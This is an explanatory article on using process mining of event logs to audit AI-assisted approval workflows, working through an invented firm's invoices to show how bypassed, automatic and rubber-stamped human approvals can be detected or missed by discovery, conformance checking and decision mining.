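# Process mining of event logs to reconstruct decision paths in AI-assisted workflows

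## What an event log records and how an approval can lose its substance

Process mining reconstructs how an organisation carries out its work from the records its software keeps. When a clerk enters an invoice, a manager releases it and a payment run sends the money, each step usually leaves a row in a database, with a time and a login. Sorted by invoice, those rows show the route each invoice took. An auditor or a manager can then compare that route with the written procedure and see where they differ.

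The comparison has a new use now that firms put AI tools into such procedures. A tool may score a case, route it to a particular desk, or decide it outright, while the written procedure still requires a person's approval. The records of thousands of cases are the obvious place to check whether that approval still happens and whether it still has any substance.

The field is older than these tools. The computer scientist Wil van der Aalst coined its name in a research proposal, and his book *Process Mining* dates the start of research to the late 1990s. ProM, an open-source process mining platform, came out in 2004 with 29 plug-ins and now has over 1,500. Vendors also sell more than 40 commercial tools. The IEEE, a professional body for engineers, set up a task force on process mining in 2009. *Process Mining Manifesto*, published in 2011 by van der Aalst, Adriansyah and colleagues, records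 that the task force standardised XES (eXtensible Event Stream), a file format for exchanging logs, in 2010. The task force says more than 75 people and 50 organisations contributed to the manifesto. XES became a formal IEEE standard in 2016, and a 2023 revision added extensions for software telemetry, the timestamped records that programs produce as they run.

### Events, cases, traces and variants

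Process mining starts from an event log, a table in which every row is an event: one recorded step. Take an invented firm whose procedure for invoices over €10,000 has four steps. A clerk registers the invoice, an AI tool scores it and recommends approval or rejection, a person decides, and the firm pays. A rejection ends the case. Five rows of the firm's log might look like this:

| Case | Activity | Timestamp | Resource | Result |
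|---|---|---|---|---|
| INV-1041 | Register | 3 March, 09:12 | Peters | |
| INV-1041 | Score | 3 March, 09:13 | svc-score | recommends approval |
| INV-1042 | Register | 3 March, 09:20 | Peters | |
| INV-1041 | Decide | 3 March, 14:47 | Weber | approved |
| INV-1041 | Pay | 5 March, 08:00 | svc-pay | |

A case is one run of the process, here one invoice, and rows with the same value in the case column belong to the same invoice. The activity is the name of the step, and the timestamp is when it happened. The resource is the person, bot or account that the system recorded as performing the event. Peters and Weber are people, while svc-score and svc-pay are service accounts, logins that belong to software rather than to a named person. The last column is one of any number of extra columns a log can have.

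Van der Aalst notes that most tools need only the case, the activity and the timestamp, and that the resource is optional. A log without a resource column can therefore meet the tools' requirements but give no way to tell a manager's decision from a program's. Even when the column exists, it can be ambiguous. Van der Aalst and colleagues define the resource as the person or device "executing or initiating" the activity, so if a manager started a batch of decisions and a program carried it out, the log could list either one.

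The four rows of INV-1041, in time order, are its trace. The sequence of activity names in that trace (register, score, decide, pay) is a variant, which INV-1041 shares with every other invoice that went through the same steps in the same order. Variants compress a log a great deal. In van der Aalst's teaching example, 6,400 events about the making of 800 pizzas reduce to six variants, which differ only in the order in which cheese, tomato and salami are added. But a variant keeps only the activities and their order, so every other attribute is lost, including the resource.

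Van der Aalst and colleagues divide process mining into three tasks:

- Discovery takes a log and produces a model of the process, a kind of flow chart, with no prior information about how the process should run.
- Conformance checking takes a log and an existing model or rule and finds where they differ. The rule can be as short as "no payment without a decision by a person".
- Enhancement uses the log to extend or correct a model, for instance by adding the waiting times between steps.

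Searching for lost approvals is mostly conformance checking, which compares a log with a process model, and the result depends on where the model came from. Van der Aalst points out that hand-made models often describe how a process should run, whereas models discovered from a log describe what happened. If a firm discovers its model from a log in which a hundred invoices went straight from scoring to payment, the model may well show the approval decision as optional. Checking the log against that model would then flag none of those invoices.

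### Where the rows come from

Business systems rarely store a table as tidy as the one above, so somebody has to extract it. Fahland (2022), in *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs*, calls extraction an act of modelling because the analyst chooses which column counts as the case and which as the activity, although the timestamp comes with the data. His practice table has 32 rows from a business that ships goods to customers. It records orders, deliveries, customers and users, any of which could be the case.

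The choice of case can make a step disappear. If the order is the case, order 56 in Fahland's table has a payment, a Walkman added to the parcel, an aborted packing job and an archiving event, but no shipment. If the delivery is the case, the table shows that the Walkman left two days later in delivery 623, whose shipping event carries the number of a different order. In the same way, if managers approve purchase orders but the log follows invoices, every invoice will seem to lack an approval. Object-centric event logs are meant to solve this problem by letting one event belong to an order, an invoice and a model output at once.

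Much of the raw data is stored in enterprise resource planning (ERP) systems, the software suites that run purchasing, stock and accounts. *An Event Data Extraction Approach from SAP ERP for Process Mining* (Berti, Park and colleagues, 2021) examines the system made by SAP, a German vendor that held 22.5% of the ERP market in 2017. Purchase requisitions, orders, invoices and payments each have their own tables, and the creation of a record can serve as an event. Change tables store later changes to the record. According to SAP, a change document has a header and one or more items, and an item for an updated field holds its old and new value. The fields that SAP lists for the change as a whole map almost directly onto those of an event log: the key of the changed object (case), the transaction code (activity), date and time (timestamp) and user name (resource).

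A changed field must be given an activity name before it can serve as an event in the log. Berti and colleagues suggest naming it after the transaction that made the change, the field that changed, or a comparison of the old and new values. If a manager releases a blocked invoice, the first method might name the event "change invoice" and the second "status changed". Only the comparison gives "invoice released", so an analyst who used either of the other methods could search the finished log for approvals and find none. In addition, when someone updates a record, SAP writes an entry only for changed fields that its data dictionary flags as relevant. If nobody flagged the release field, releases leave no such entry.

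Software that routes documents for approval keeps something closer to a ready-made log. According to Microsoft, a document's workflow history in its Dynamics 365 business suite includes the time of submission, tracking details and associated work items, such as an approval that someone has to give. Van der Aalst and colleagues grade logs on five levels of maturity and put those of traditional workflow systems on the second-highest, as trustworthy and complete. They put ERP tables one level lower, as trustworthy but not necessarily complete. This difference matters a good deal for approvals, because a payment recorded in an ERP table is good evidence that the payment was made, but a missing approval is much weaker evidence that nobody gave one.

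### Bypassed, automatic and hollowed-out approvals

A **bypassed approval** means that a case went ahead without the required decision step. At the invented firm, the trace would run register, score, pay, or the decision would have a later timestamp than the payment. This can happen without anyone deliberately breaking a rule. Copilot Studio is Microsoft's tool for building AI agents and automated flows. Microsoft says the conditions between its approval stages can approve a request, reject it, send it elsewhere or "skip stages entirely", all without manual intervention. An older example in Microsoft's *Set up vendor invoice workflows* contains the condition "Is the total amount under 10,000?". If an administrator mistypes a figure like that, invoices can stop reaching a person without anyone intending it. But if the procedure requires no decision on an invoice of €8,000, a workflow that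 skips the stage has not bypassed an approval.

In an **automatic approval**, the decision step takes place, but software performs it. Vendors now sell this as a feature. Microsoft's *FAQ for AI Approvals* describes a stage in which an AI model checks a request against the customer's business rules and returns "Approved" or "Rejected" with a rationale. In Microsoft's example, the stage approves travel requests that comply with policy, stay within budget and come in well ahead of the trip. In a log, such a case has all its events in the right order. The resource column shows a service account instead of a person's name, unless the software works under an employee's login. The FAQ also says that people keep control of important decisions, but someone at the customer has to specify which decisions those are, and a log is one of the few places where an outsider could check how that worked in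 practice. Some procedures permit automatic approval, but the invented firm's requires a decision by a person.

A **hollowed-out approval** is one that a person recorded without examining the case. Software can make this easier. Microsoft's *Workflow history summary* covers an addition to Dynamics 365 that shows approvers an AI-generated summary of a document's workflow history. An approver may open the invoice after reading the summary, or may approve it from the summary alone. In either case, the log contains a decision event at the expected step, under the approver's name.

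The signs that an approval has lost its substance are therefore indirect. An approver who decides within seconds, or who always follows the tool's recommendation, is suspicious, but easy cases and a good tool would produce the same pattern. It is also hard to tell how long a review took unless the log records when it started. Fahland's table has a column for the stage of each activity, which shows that Alice started packing order 35 at 12:09 and finished at 16:00. The five rows of the invented log record only completions. Weber's decision came five hours and 34 minutes after the score, but the invoice could have spent nearly all of that time in a queue.

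### The invented firm's first quarter

In the quarter after the tool arrived, the firm handled 2,000 invoices over €10,000. The figures are as invented as the firm.

| Decision step in the log | Invoices | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Decision by a person, tool recommended approval | 1,500 | 1,490 approved, 10 rejected |
| Decision by a person, tool recommended rejection | 200 | 185 rejected, 15 approved |
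| Decision by the tool's service account | 200 | all approved and paid |
| No decision event | 100 | all paid |

Assume that the tool scored every invoice and that the firm paid every one that a person approved. The quarter's 7,705 events then shrink to three variants, with R, S, D and P for the four steps and the number of cases as an exponent:

L = [⟨R, S, D, P⟩¹⁷⁰⁵, ⟨R, S, D⟩¹⁹⁵, ⟨R, S, P⟩¹⁰⁰]

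The 100 invoices without a decision event form their own variant. People rejected the 195 invoices that stop after the decision. The largest variant combines 200 automatic approvals with 1,505 approvals by people, and the analyst can tell them apart only by checking the resource column.

The counts do not reveal hollowed-out approvals. People followed the recommendation in 1,675 of their 1,700 decisions, but the number of hollow approvals among those could be anywhere from none to most.

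The figure of 200 is more reliable than the figure of 100 because it counts rows that exist, while the 100 is inferred from missing rows. A manager may have approved some of those 100 invoices by e-mail or telephone. This would be an off-system step, meaning work on a case that leaves no event in the analysed systems. A single quarter of data also cannot link any of this to the tool, because the firm may have been paying occasional invoices without a decision for years.

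Which of the three losses, then, can an event log show, and what must the log contain to show it?

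## Rebuilding the path and finding missing approvals

A bypassed approval is the easiest of the three losses to look for because it changes the sequence of activities in a trace. Software can reconstruct the paths that cases took, but its usual simplifications tend to remove the cases that skipped a step.

### From traces to a graph

Most process mining tools begin with a directly-follows graph. Each activity is a node, and an arrow runs from one activity to another if the second ever came immediately after the first in the same case. The number on the arrow counts how often this happened. Van der Aalst, in *Foundations of Process Discovery*, adds an artificial start and end to every trace, so the graph also counts how cases began and ended. For the invented firm's 2,000 invoices, with R, S, D and P again standing for register, score, decide and pay, the counts are:

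| Arrow | Invoices |
|---|---|
| start → R | 2,000 |
| R → S | 2,000 |
| S → D | 1,900 |
| S → P | 100 |
| D → P | 1,705 |
| D → end | 195 |
| P → end | 1,805 |

The 100 invoices that the firm paid without a recorded decision appear as the arrow from S to P. This arrow is easy to see among four activities, but real graphs are far more crowded, partly because of the method. An arrow shows only that one activity directly followed another. If two checks can happen in either order, arrows run both ways between them and the graph contains a loop, even if no case repeated a check. In *A practitioner's guide to process mining*, van der Aalst (2019) simulated 10,000 cases of a process with seven activities, some of which ran independently of each other. The cases fell into 1,159 variants, and the graph linked almost every activity to every other.

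The times shown on the arrows can also mislead. In the same simulation, the average time between a request and its confirmation was 3.5 days. Disco and Celonis, two commercial tools, both reported 1.5 days because they averaged only the 2,530 cases in which the confirmation came directly after the request. An analyst who uses such an arrow to measure the time from score to decision would leave out every case with another event in between.

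### From the graph to a process model

Unlike a directly-follows graph, a process model can show, for example, that two checks must both happen but in either order. The alpha algorithm was the first discovery method that could recognise such parallel steps. It records whether either activity in each pair ever directly follows the other, and uses the pattern to build a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move from place to place as activities occur. Van der Aalst points out that the basic algorithm cannot handle steps that some cases skip. On the invented log, it would produce a net that requires all four steps, which fits neither the 100 payments without a decision nor the 195 rejected invoices.

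The inductive miner, a later algorithm, can represent skipped steps. It builds the directly-follows graph, looks for a way to cut the activities into groups, splits the log along that cut and starts again on each part, until every part contains a single activity. It tries four kinds of cut, in this order:

| Cut | Condition in the graph | Example log | Resulting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive choice | No arrow joins the groups | [⟨a⟩⁵⁰, ⟨b⟩²⁵, ⟨c⟩²⁵] | one of a, b and c |
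| Sequence | Paths lead from earlier groups to later ones and never back | [⟨a, b, c⟩¹⁰⁰] | a, then b, then c |
| Parallel | Arrows run both ways between all activities of different groups, and each group can start and end a case | a, b and c in all six orders | a, b and c in any order |
| Loop | Cases start and end in one group, and the others connect only through it | [⟨a⟩⁵⁰, ⟨a, b, a⟩²⁵, ⟨a, b, a, b, a⟩²⁵] | a, repeated after each b |

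The algorithm uses three of these cuts on one of van der Aalst's examples. Of 16 cases, ten follow a-b-c-e, five follow a-c-b-e, and one follows a-d-e. The algorithm first makes a sequence cut, which puts a at the start, e at the end and the other three activities between them. Among those three, no arrow joins d to b or c, so a choice cut separates d. Arrows run both ways between b and c, so a parallel cut separates those two. If no cut fits, the algorithm can always fall back on a model that permits the remaining activities in any order.

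The invented log needs only one cut, because all its arrows point forward in the order R, S, D, P. When the algorithm splits the log, however, the part for D contains 1,900 decisions and 100 empty traces, and the part for P contains 1,805 payments and 195 empty traces. It therefore makes both steps optional:

→(R, S, ×(D, τ), ×(P, τ))

Here → means "in this order", × means "one of these", and τ is a silent step that leaves no event. The basic inductive miner always produces a model that can replay every trace in the log. This is usually useful, but it also means that the model permits every bypass in the log.

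Because the two choices are independent, the model also permits a path that no invoice took, in which the firm registers and scores an invoice and then does nothing more. *Unlocking Non-Block-Structured Decisions* (2025) extends the inductive miner to decisions that do not fit into nested blocks of this kind. *Inductive Process Discovery from Partially Ordered Event Data* (2026) extends it to logs that do not specify the order of some events. This could help where a system stores only the dates of an approval and a payment, and both fall on the same day.

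### What the filters remove

Unfiltered graphs are hard to read, so most tools have sliders that hide whatever is rare. A variant filter drops cases with rare variants, an activity filter deletes rare activities from every case, and an arc filter removes rare arrows from the finished graph. Van der Aalst applies a variant filter to a log of 1,856 hospital patients. The six variants with more than 100 patients each are 3% of all variants but cover 57% of the patients, so the filter is a sensible way to see the normal course of treatment.

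Filtering out rare variants is a bad way to look for missing approvals, which are rare in most firms. If the analyst at the invented firm hides all variants with fewer than 150 invoices, the 100 invoices without a decision disappear, and the inductive miner now returns →(R, S, D, ×(P, τ)), in which the decision is compulsory. The decision was optional in the earlier model of the same quarter, and only the filter setting has changed.

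An arc filter with the same threshold would leave a small discrepancy in the graph. The payment node would still show 1,805 invoices, but the only remaining arrow into it would show 1,705. An activity filter can be more misleading, since it may remove the approval itself. In one example in van der Aalst's guide, half of 1,000 cases go from a to c through b, which takes two days, and the other half go directly, which takes ten. If b is an approval and the analyst filters it out, the correct graph has 1,000 cases going from a to c in six days on average. Disco showed 500 cases and ten days, and van der Aalst found in 2019 that most commercial tools produced the same wrong graph. The error arose because the tools deleted the node from the finished graph instead of recounting the log without it.

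Some discovery algorithms filter without a visible slider. Leemans, Fahland and van der Aalst adapted the inductive miner to logs with rare paths in *Discovering Block-Structured Process Models From Event Logs Containing Infrequent Behaviour*. According to *An Interdisciplinary Comparison of Sequence Modeling Methods for Next-Element Prediction* (2018), their version removes every arrow whose count is below a set share of the traces, the "noise threshold", before it looks for cuts. At the invented firm, the arrow from S to P has 100 of 2,000 invoices, or 5%, so a threshold of 8% would remove it. Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues object in *Data-driven Process Discovery* to treating all infrequent behaviour as noise, because some of it may reveal something important about the process. Van der Aalst writes in his guide that the cases outside the mainstream are likely to cause most of the compliance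 problems.

An analyst can still discover a model from the frequent variants and then check the complete log against it, in which case the 100 invoices appear as deviations. This works only while bypasses are rare. If most invoices skipped the decision, skipping it would be the most common path, and the filter might remove the invoices that a manager did approve. It is safer to base the model on the written procedure.

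### Scoring a trace against the procedure

The invented firm's procedure for an invoice that it ends up paying is to register, score, decide, and pay. One of the 100 suspicious invoices has the trace R, S, P. There are two common ways to measure how well such a trace fits the procedure.

Token replay runs the trace through a Petri net of the procedure. The net here has a place before each activity and one at the end, and each activity takes a token from the place before it and puts one in the place after it. The replay starts with a token in the first place, and registering and scoring move it along by two. Payment then needs a token in the place after the decision. There is none, so the algorithm inserts one and counts it as missing. When the trace ends, the token that was waiting for the decision is still there, and the algorithm counts it as remaining. Including the token that starts the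 case and the one that the algorithm takes out at the end, the replay has produced four tokens and consumed four:

fitness = ½(1 − missing/consumed) + ½(1 − remaining/produced) = ½(1 − ¼) + ½(1 − ¼) = 0.75

*A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025) interprets a missing token of this kind as a sign that the case skipped a required activity. The missing token's position is more useful than the score. According to *A Novel Token-Based Replay Technique to Speed Up Conformance Checking* (2020), the original software for token replay had measures for individual places, so an analyst could see which part of a model caused the problem.

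An alignment pairs the trace with the most similar path that the model allows:

| | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | R | S | – | P |
| Model | R | S | D | P |

A move has no penalty when both rows show the same activity. A log-only move is an event that the model does not allow at that point, and a model-only move is a step that the model requires but the log lacks. Each usually has a penalty of 1, and the algorithm looks for the combination of moves with the lowest total penalty. This invoice has one model-only move, the decision, so its total is 1. In the worst case, nothing would match, and the three log-only moves and four model-only moves would total 7. The fitness is therefore 1 − 1/7, or 0.86.

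That is a high score for an invoice that the firm paid without any recorded decision. It is high because every step has the same weight and the invoice has most of the steps. The same happens with whole logs. *Replaying History on Process Models for Conformance Checking and Performance Analysis* (van der Aalst, Adriansyah and van Dongen) compares 1,391 reimbursement claims with a model that only 455 of them fit completely, and the fitness is still 0.8. For the invented firm, the fitness is even higher. If the model also lets a rejected invoice end after the decision, the 100 bypasses add a penalty of 100 out of a worst case of 13,705, and the quarter gets a fitness of 0.993. The 200 approvals by the tool's service account do not lower it, because their activities are in the right order.

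The analyst can change the weights. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest that skipping a payment might carry much more weight than skipping a minor check. If a missing decision has a weight of 10 and everything else has a weight of 1, the fitness of the trace R, S, P falls from 0.86 to 0.38. But the fitness then mostly reflects the weight the analyst chose, and a reader who sees only the quarter's average still cannot tell how many invoices lacked a decision.

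An alignment can also leave it unclear what went wrong. If someone recorded the decision after the payment, the trace is R, S, P, D, and two alignments share the lowest cost of 2. One treats the decision as misplaced and the other the payment, but the software may show only one of them.

Two recent methods are meant to check conformance without exposing the underlying data, which would suit a firm that wants an outsider to test its approvals. *A Privacy-Preserving Approach to Conformance Checking* (2026) computes alignments but leaves model-only moves for future work. A missing approval is a model-only move, so the method cannot yet identify it as one. *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption* (2026) uses token replay, which counts missing tokens, and homomorphic encryption, which allows calculation on encrypted data.

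### Testing the rule itself

The more direct way to find a missing approval is to check every case against a declarative rule, which sets one condition that each case must meet and does not restrict the rest of the process. An example is "Pay only after decide". Of the invented firm's 2,000 invoices, 100 break this rule, and the software can list them by invoice number.

This rule uses only the activities and their order, so the 200 automatic approvals pass. To catch them, the analyst needs a second rule, "decide only by a person", which compares the resource column with a list of accounts that belong to people. This second rule misses the 100 bypasses, because an invoice with no decision event cannot break a rule about who decides. The second rule alone passes 1,800 invoices, and only 1,700 invoices pass both.

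Four possible traces show how differently the methods treat the same facts. The fitness values assume the four-step procedure.

| Trace | Replay fitness | Alignment fitness | Pay only after decide | Decide only by a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, S, D by a person, P | 1.00 | 1.00 | pass | pass |
| R, S, D by the tool, P | 1.00 | 1.00 | pass | fail |
| R, S, P | 0.75 | 0.86 | fail | pass |
| R, S, P, D by a person | 0.80 | 0.75 | fail | pass |

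The two fitness scores even disagree about whether a late decision is better or worse than none, whereas the first rule rejects both traces.

Rules can also miss problems, because they test only the conditions someone wrote down. For example, a payment that follows a rejection would pass both rules in the table, so a careful analyst would require an earlier decision with the result "approved". Auditors use the same kind of rule to test segregation of duties, by requiring that two steps have different resources. A failed rule proves only that the log has no suitable decision event, since the approval may have happened outside the system.

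### Checking invoices that are still open

The same tests can run on a live stream of events, but open cases are incomplete. An invoice whose trace so far is R, S may just be waiting for its decision, yet an ordinary alignment would count two missing steps as deviations. *Scalable Online Conformance Checking Using Incremental Prefix-Alignment Computation* (2021) therefore compares the trace with the beginning of a permitted path. The invoice then has no deviations while it waits, and one as soon as a payment arrives without a decision. Optimal alignments take a lot of computing, however, and *I Will Survive* (2022) notes that algorithms that produce suboptimal ones introduce an error. These algorithms can overstate a deviation.

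To check the rule "pay only after decide", the software only has to store whether each open invoice has had a decision. Timing is harder, because the alarm can't stop a payment if the payment event reaches the stream after the money has left. A firm that wants to prevent payments without a decision has to run the check before the payment run starts, using the version of the procedure that applies that day.

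### When the procedure changes

These checks all assume that the written procedure is the right standard, which may not be true. The procedure may be years out of date, and staff may depart from it for good reasons. Those deviations are evidence of a fault in the document, not of misconduct. A firm can also rewrite its procedure to let a new tool approve invoices, and the tool's approvals will then conform fully even though no person has looked at the invoices.

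The model can also be too permissive to catch deviations. Van der Aalst and colleagues discuss one that replays all 1,391 reimbursement claims without any deviation. But it would also accept a claim that somebody registered, decided five times in a row and rejected, without ever examining it.

Part of the answer is to keep dated versions of the written procedure. Van der Aalst asks whether a model of a changing process should describe the past week or the past year, and a similar question arises over which version of the procedure to check against. Suppose the invented firm amended its procedure in the middle of the quarter to let the tool decide, and the tool made 80 of its 200 approvals before the amendment and 120 after it. Checking all 200 against the old text would give 200 violations, while using the new text would give none. The correct count is 80, which the analyst can calculate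 only if the firm kept both texts and the date of the change.

The analyst can tell from the dates which rule applied to an invoice. To judge whether breaking the rule was wrong, the analyst has to go through the deviations with the people who handled them. A hundred invoices are few enough to discuss one by one. A clerk might explain that some were instalments under a contract that a manager had already approved. The analyst should ask to see that contract, which should be on file, because the person giving the explanation may be the one who skipped the step. If the same good explanation keeps coming up, the firm has a reason to amend the procedure.

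Even then, an invoice can conform to the procedure without any person having overseen it. It therefore makes sense to report, alongside the number of deviations, how many invoices the firm paid with no recorded decision by a person, whatever the procedure said at the time. For the invented quarter, that figure is 300, and amending the procedure can't change it.

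## Testing whether approvers decide or follow the model's score

The 1,700 invoices at the invented firm that pass both rules may still include some that people approved without assessing them. One way to check is to find out what the approvers' decisions depended on. If approvers assessed the invoices, their decisions should vary with the invoices' contents and not only with the tool's recommendation.

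### From a decision point to a rule

Decision mining is a method for finding such dependencies in an event log. Rozinat and van der Aalst described it in 2006 in *Decision Mining in Business Processes*, and later versions use the same basic steps.

The analyst starts from a process model and locates a decision point, a place where a case can take one of several paths. The software then makes one row per case. The row holds the data recorded before the case reached the decision point, and its last column holds the path the case took. Predicting the last column from the others is an ordinary classification problem. Rozinat and van der Aalst used C4.5, an algorithm that builds decision trees. A decision tree splits the cases on one column at a time until most of the cases in each branch took the same path.

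The example is an insurer that handles liability claims. After registration, a claim gets either a full check or a shorter check of the policy alone. The algorithm derives a rule from the amount, the customer number and the type of policy: a claim gets the full check if the amount is over 500 and the policy is "normal".

Later in the same process, the insurer pays or rejects the claim, and the mined rule for this choice depends only on the status recorded in the evaluation step. The rule is correct, but it doesn't explain why the evaluator approved the claim. An analyst at the invented firm would have the same problem with the choice between payment and the end of the case, because the result "approved" predicts payment perfectly. The useful decision point is one step earlier, where the outcome for INV-1041 is Weber's verdict and the data are whatever the firm had on record at 14:47 on 3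 March. The analyst has to exclude anything recorded in a later step. For example, if a clerk marks invoices as disputed after a rejection, a decision tree that includes this mark will predict rejections almost perfectly without explaining why they happened.

The original method needed a log that fitted the model completely. De Leoni and van der Aalst removed this limitation in *Data-Aware Process Mining* (2013) by aligning each trace with the model, as in conformance checking, before collecting the data at each decision point. On a simulated log of 3,000 loan applications, their software recovered all seven conditions they had built in. It still found all seven after they deleted 20% of the events at random, but only two after they deleted 40%.

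This tolerance of gaps causes a problem when studying approvals, because the algorithm also learns from steps that the alignment inserted. If the model has separate activities for approving and rejecting, the alignment inserts an approval for each of the firm's 100 payments without a decision, and the tree then learns from approvals that nobody recorded. The analyst should leave out those invoices, along with the 200 that the tool's service account approved.

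### When the log lacks the reason

An ordinary decision tree predicts one outcome for each combination of data values. This assumes that the log contains everything that affected the decision, and Mannhardt, de Leoni and colleagues argue in *Decision Mining Revisited* (2016) that it rarely does. Their method trains a second tree on the cases that the first got wrong and lets the resulting rules overlap.

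One test of overlapping decision rules used the records of 1,056 hospital patients with suspected sepsis. An ordinary decision tree assigned patients with a lactate measurement to normal care and the others to no admission, and never predicted intensive care. The overlapping rules allowed either normal or intensive care for patients who had a lactate measurement and low blood pressure. The final choice probably depended on circumstances missing from the log.

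The method adds little when approvers can only approve or reject, even though overrides are exactly the cases that the first tree gets wrong. If the first tree predicts approval, every case it got wrong is a rejection, so the second tree has nothing left to distinguish. It can show only that invoices with a recommendation to approve are sometimes rejected. The analysis would be more informative if approvers had a third option, such as asking the supplier for a missing document.

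Sometimes the missing reason is in another table. *Extracting Process-Aware Decision Models from Object-Centric Process Data* (Goossens, De Smedt and Vanthienen, 2024) gives the example of a publisher judging a manuscript. The verdict depends partly on a reviewer's score, which is recorded for the book, and partly on how many books the author has already published, which is recorded for the author. Similarly, an approver who rejects invoices from a supplier with a history of double billing will seem arbitrary if the log covers only invoices. Their algorithm can combine such data, but they demonstrated it only on artificial logs.

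A rule can predict every decision correctly and still misrepresent how people made those decisions. *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results* (Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma, 2021) describes a simulation of 2,000 workpieces that pass inspection if three measurements lie within the tolerances on the drawing. An ordinary decision tree predicted the result with 100% accuracy but found none of the six true conditions. It had learned fixed numbers close to the tolerances in that data set, so its predictions could be wrong if the drawing changed.

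Scheibel and Rinderle-Ma compared three methods on a real loan log and found them 70% to 73% accurate. One method reached that accuracy using the rule that the credit score must differ from the monthly cost, which makes no sense as a reason for a loan decision. They advise analysts to treat mined rules as candidates for an expert to judge, and to accept that there may be no meaningful rule to find.

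### The override rate and what it leaves open

For the invented firm, the mined rule will almost certainly be "do what the tool recommends", which predicts 1,675 of the 1,700 human decisions, or 98.5%. That is only 10 percentage points better than a rule that always predicts approval, which would get 88.5% right.

The override rate is the share of human decisions that depart from the model's recommendation. Approvers overrode the model in 25 of 1,700 decisions, or 1.5%. They overrode 7.5% of the recommendations to reject but only 0.7% of the recommendations to approve.

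Information theory can separate the influence of the recommendation from that of the invoice. Let D be the decision, R the recommendation and F the case facts, meaning whatever else the approver could have known about the invoice. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits, and a fair coin toss has 1 bit. If nobody knows the recommendation, the uncertainty about a decision is

H(D) = −0.885 log₂ 0.885 − 0.115 log₂ 0.115 ≈ 0.51 bits

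The uncertainty is only 0.058 bits among the invoices with a recommendation to approve, and 0.384 bits among those with a recommendation to reject. The weighted average is

H(D | R) = (1,500 × 0.058 + 200 × 0.384) / 1,700 ≈ 0.10 bits

So the recommendation removes about four fifths of the uncertainty. The conditional information measures how much of the rest the case facts remove:

I(D; F | R) = H(D | R) − H(D | R, F)

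The conditional mutual information between the decisions and the facts, given the recommendation, is zero if decisions on invoices with the same recommendation are unrelated to the facts. At this firm it cannot exceed 0.10 bits, because that is all the uncertainty about the decision that remains once the recommendation is known.

Suppose the log also records whether each invoice matches its purchase order:

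| Recommendation | Purchase order | Approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | matches | 1,460 | 0 |
| Approve | differs | 30 | 10 |
| Reject | matches | 15 | 5 |
| Reject | differs | 0 | 180 |

The remaining uncertainty is now 0.03 bits, so the conditional information is about 0.07 bits. The approvers evidently reacted to the purchase order, or to something correlated with it. Comparing accuracy would barely reveal this, because a decision tree that uses only the recommendation gets 98.5% of the decisions right and one that uses both columns gets 99.1%.

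However, twenty-five overrides are very few, and a real invoice table may have fifty columns, so one column is likely to separate the overrides from the rest by chance. To guard against this, the analyst can randomly shuffle the decisions among invoices with the same recommendation and recalculate the conditional information, repeat this a thousand times, and count how often the shuffled data give a value at least as high as the real data.

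Even a figure that passes this test does not explain the other 1,675 decisions. The table above, with its override rate and conditional information, could come from an office where approvers read every invoice and usually find that the tool was right. It could also come from one where they click through the list and stop only when the screen shows a warning about the purchase order. Conditional information of zero would not prove hollowing out either, because careful approvers will have nothing to add if the tool already uses every relevant fact correctly.

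The override rate should therefore be read alongside the tool's error rate. If the tool is wrong on 1.5% of the invoices, perfect approvers would override it about 25 times. If it is wrong on 10%, they would override it 170 times, and 25 overrides would be alarming.

### Evidence that someone looked

If the log records when the approver opened each case, the analyst can compare each approver's decision times on easy and hard cases, using a measure of difficulty chosen in advance, such as the number of pages. If an approver takes 20 seconds over a one-page invoice and 21 seconds over one with thirty pages of attachments, he probably doesn't read the attachments. Long times are weaker evidence of care, because the approver may have left the invoice open while at lunch, and some systems record false timestamps.

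Targets can also distort handling times. An article republished by PNHP, a US doctors' organisation, describes dashboards from early 2022 at the health insurer Cigna. The dashboards listed a handling time of four minutes for a prior authorisation, which is the insurer's advance approval of an expensive treatment. Debby Day, a former Cigna medical director, recalled colleagues telling her they could not do these cases well in four minutes. Where such a target exists, uniform times may reflect the target rather than a lack of interest in the cases.

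Access records can show whether the approver opened the documents before deciding. They don't prove that the approver read them, but an approver who never opened a document has seen only the summary screen, unless the document also came by e-mail. Suppose the invented firm's approvers opened 160 of the 200 invoices that the tool recommended rejecting, but only 300 of the 1,500 that it recommended approving. They would be trusting the tool mostly when it recommends approval, so the 1,200 unopened invoices in that group would be the ones to examine first.

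*Adoption Telemetry* (Young, 2026) proposes recording the outcome of each piece of an AI agent's work: completed without review, accepted by a person after review, overridden by a person, handed to a person by design, or abandoned halfway. Young argues that without this field, nobody can tell whether a reviewer approved the work or the review was bypassed. The distinction is useful, but an approval given with little scrutiny would still count as "reviewed and accepted", so the field also needs evidence of how carefully the person reviewed the work.

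The proposal is also far from a working test. Young has not implemented this part, partly because many systems do not link a person's later action to the agent's earlier output. He says the paper's thresholds for other signs of adoption are unvalidated, and he tried them only on simulated staff. There is no normal override rate to compare a firm's rate with. Young cites a pooled rate near 90% for alerts in clinical software, but dismissing a pop-up warning differs from reversing a recommendation on an invoice.

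The firm can instead measure how many of the tool's errors its approvers catch. It could sample 200 of the 1,675 decisions that followed the recommendation and give them to a second reviewer who can't see the tool's output. If that reviewer finds ten clear mistakes, the whole group probably contains about 84. Even if all 25 overrides were right, the approvers would have caught only 25 of roughly 109 errors, or 23%. The overrides need the same check, because an approver who overrides good recommendations at random would look independent in the statistics.

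Complaints and appeals are a poor substitute for this sample because suppliers will complain about wrongly rejected invoices, but nobody complains about invoices that the firm should not have paid.

If the tool turns a numerical score into a recommendation, the analyst can also look at cases near the threshold. Suppose the tool recommends approval for scores of 70 or more. Invoices that score 69 and 71 are much alike, so approvers who judge them on their merits should approve similar shares of both. If 6 of the 40 invoices just below the threshold were approved (15%) and 38 of the 40 just above it (95%), that would be strong evidence that approvers followed the recommendation in these cases. This evidence would apply only to borderline invoices, where even a careful approver might use the tool to break a tie. The analyst must also make sure that nothing else changes at 70, such as which desk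 receives the invoice.

### Planting wrong recommendations

All of this evidence comes from ordinary work, where nobody knows for certain which recommendations were wrong. A firm can also plant recommendations that it knows are wrong. It prepares realistic invoices with a known fault, attaches a recommendation to approve them, mixes them into the normal queue and counts how many the approvers reject. The payment system has to block the planted invoices whatever the approvers decide, and the log has to mark them so that they do not distort later analyses.

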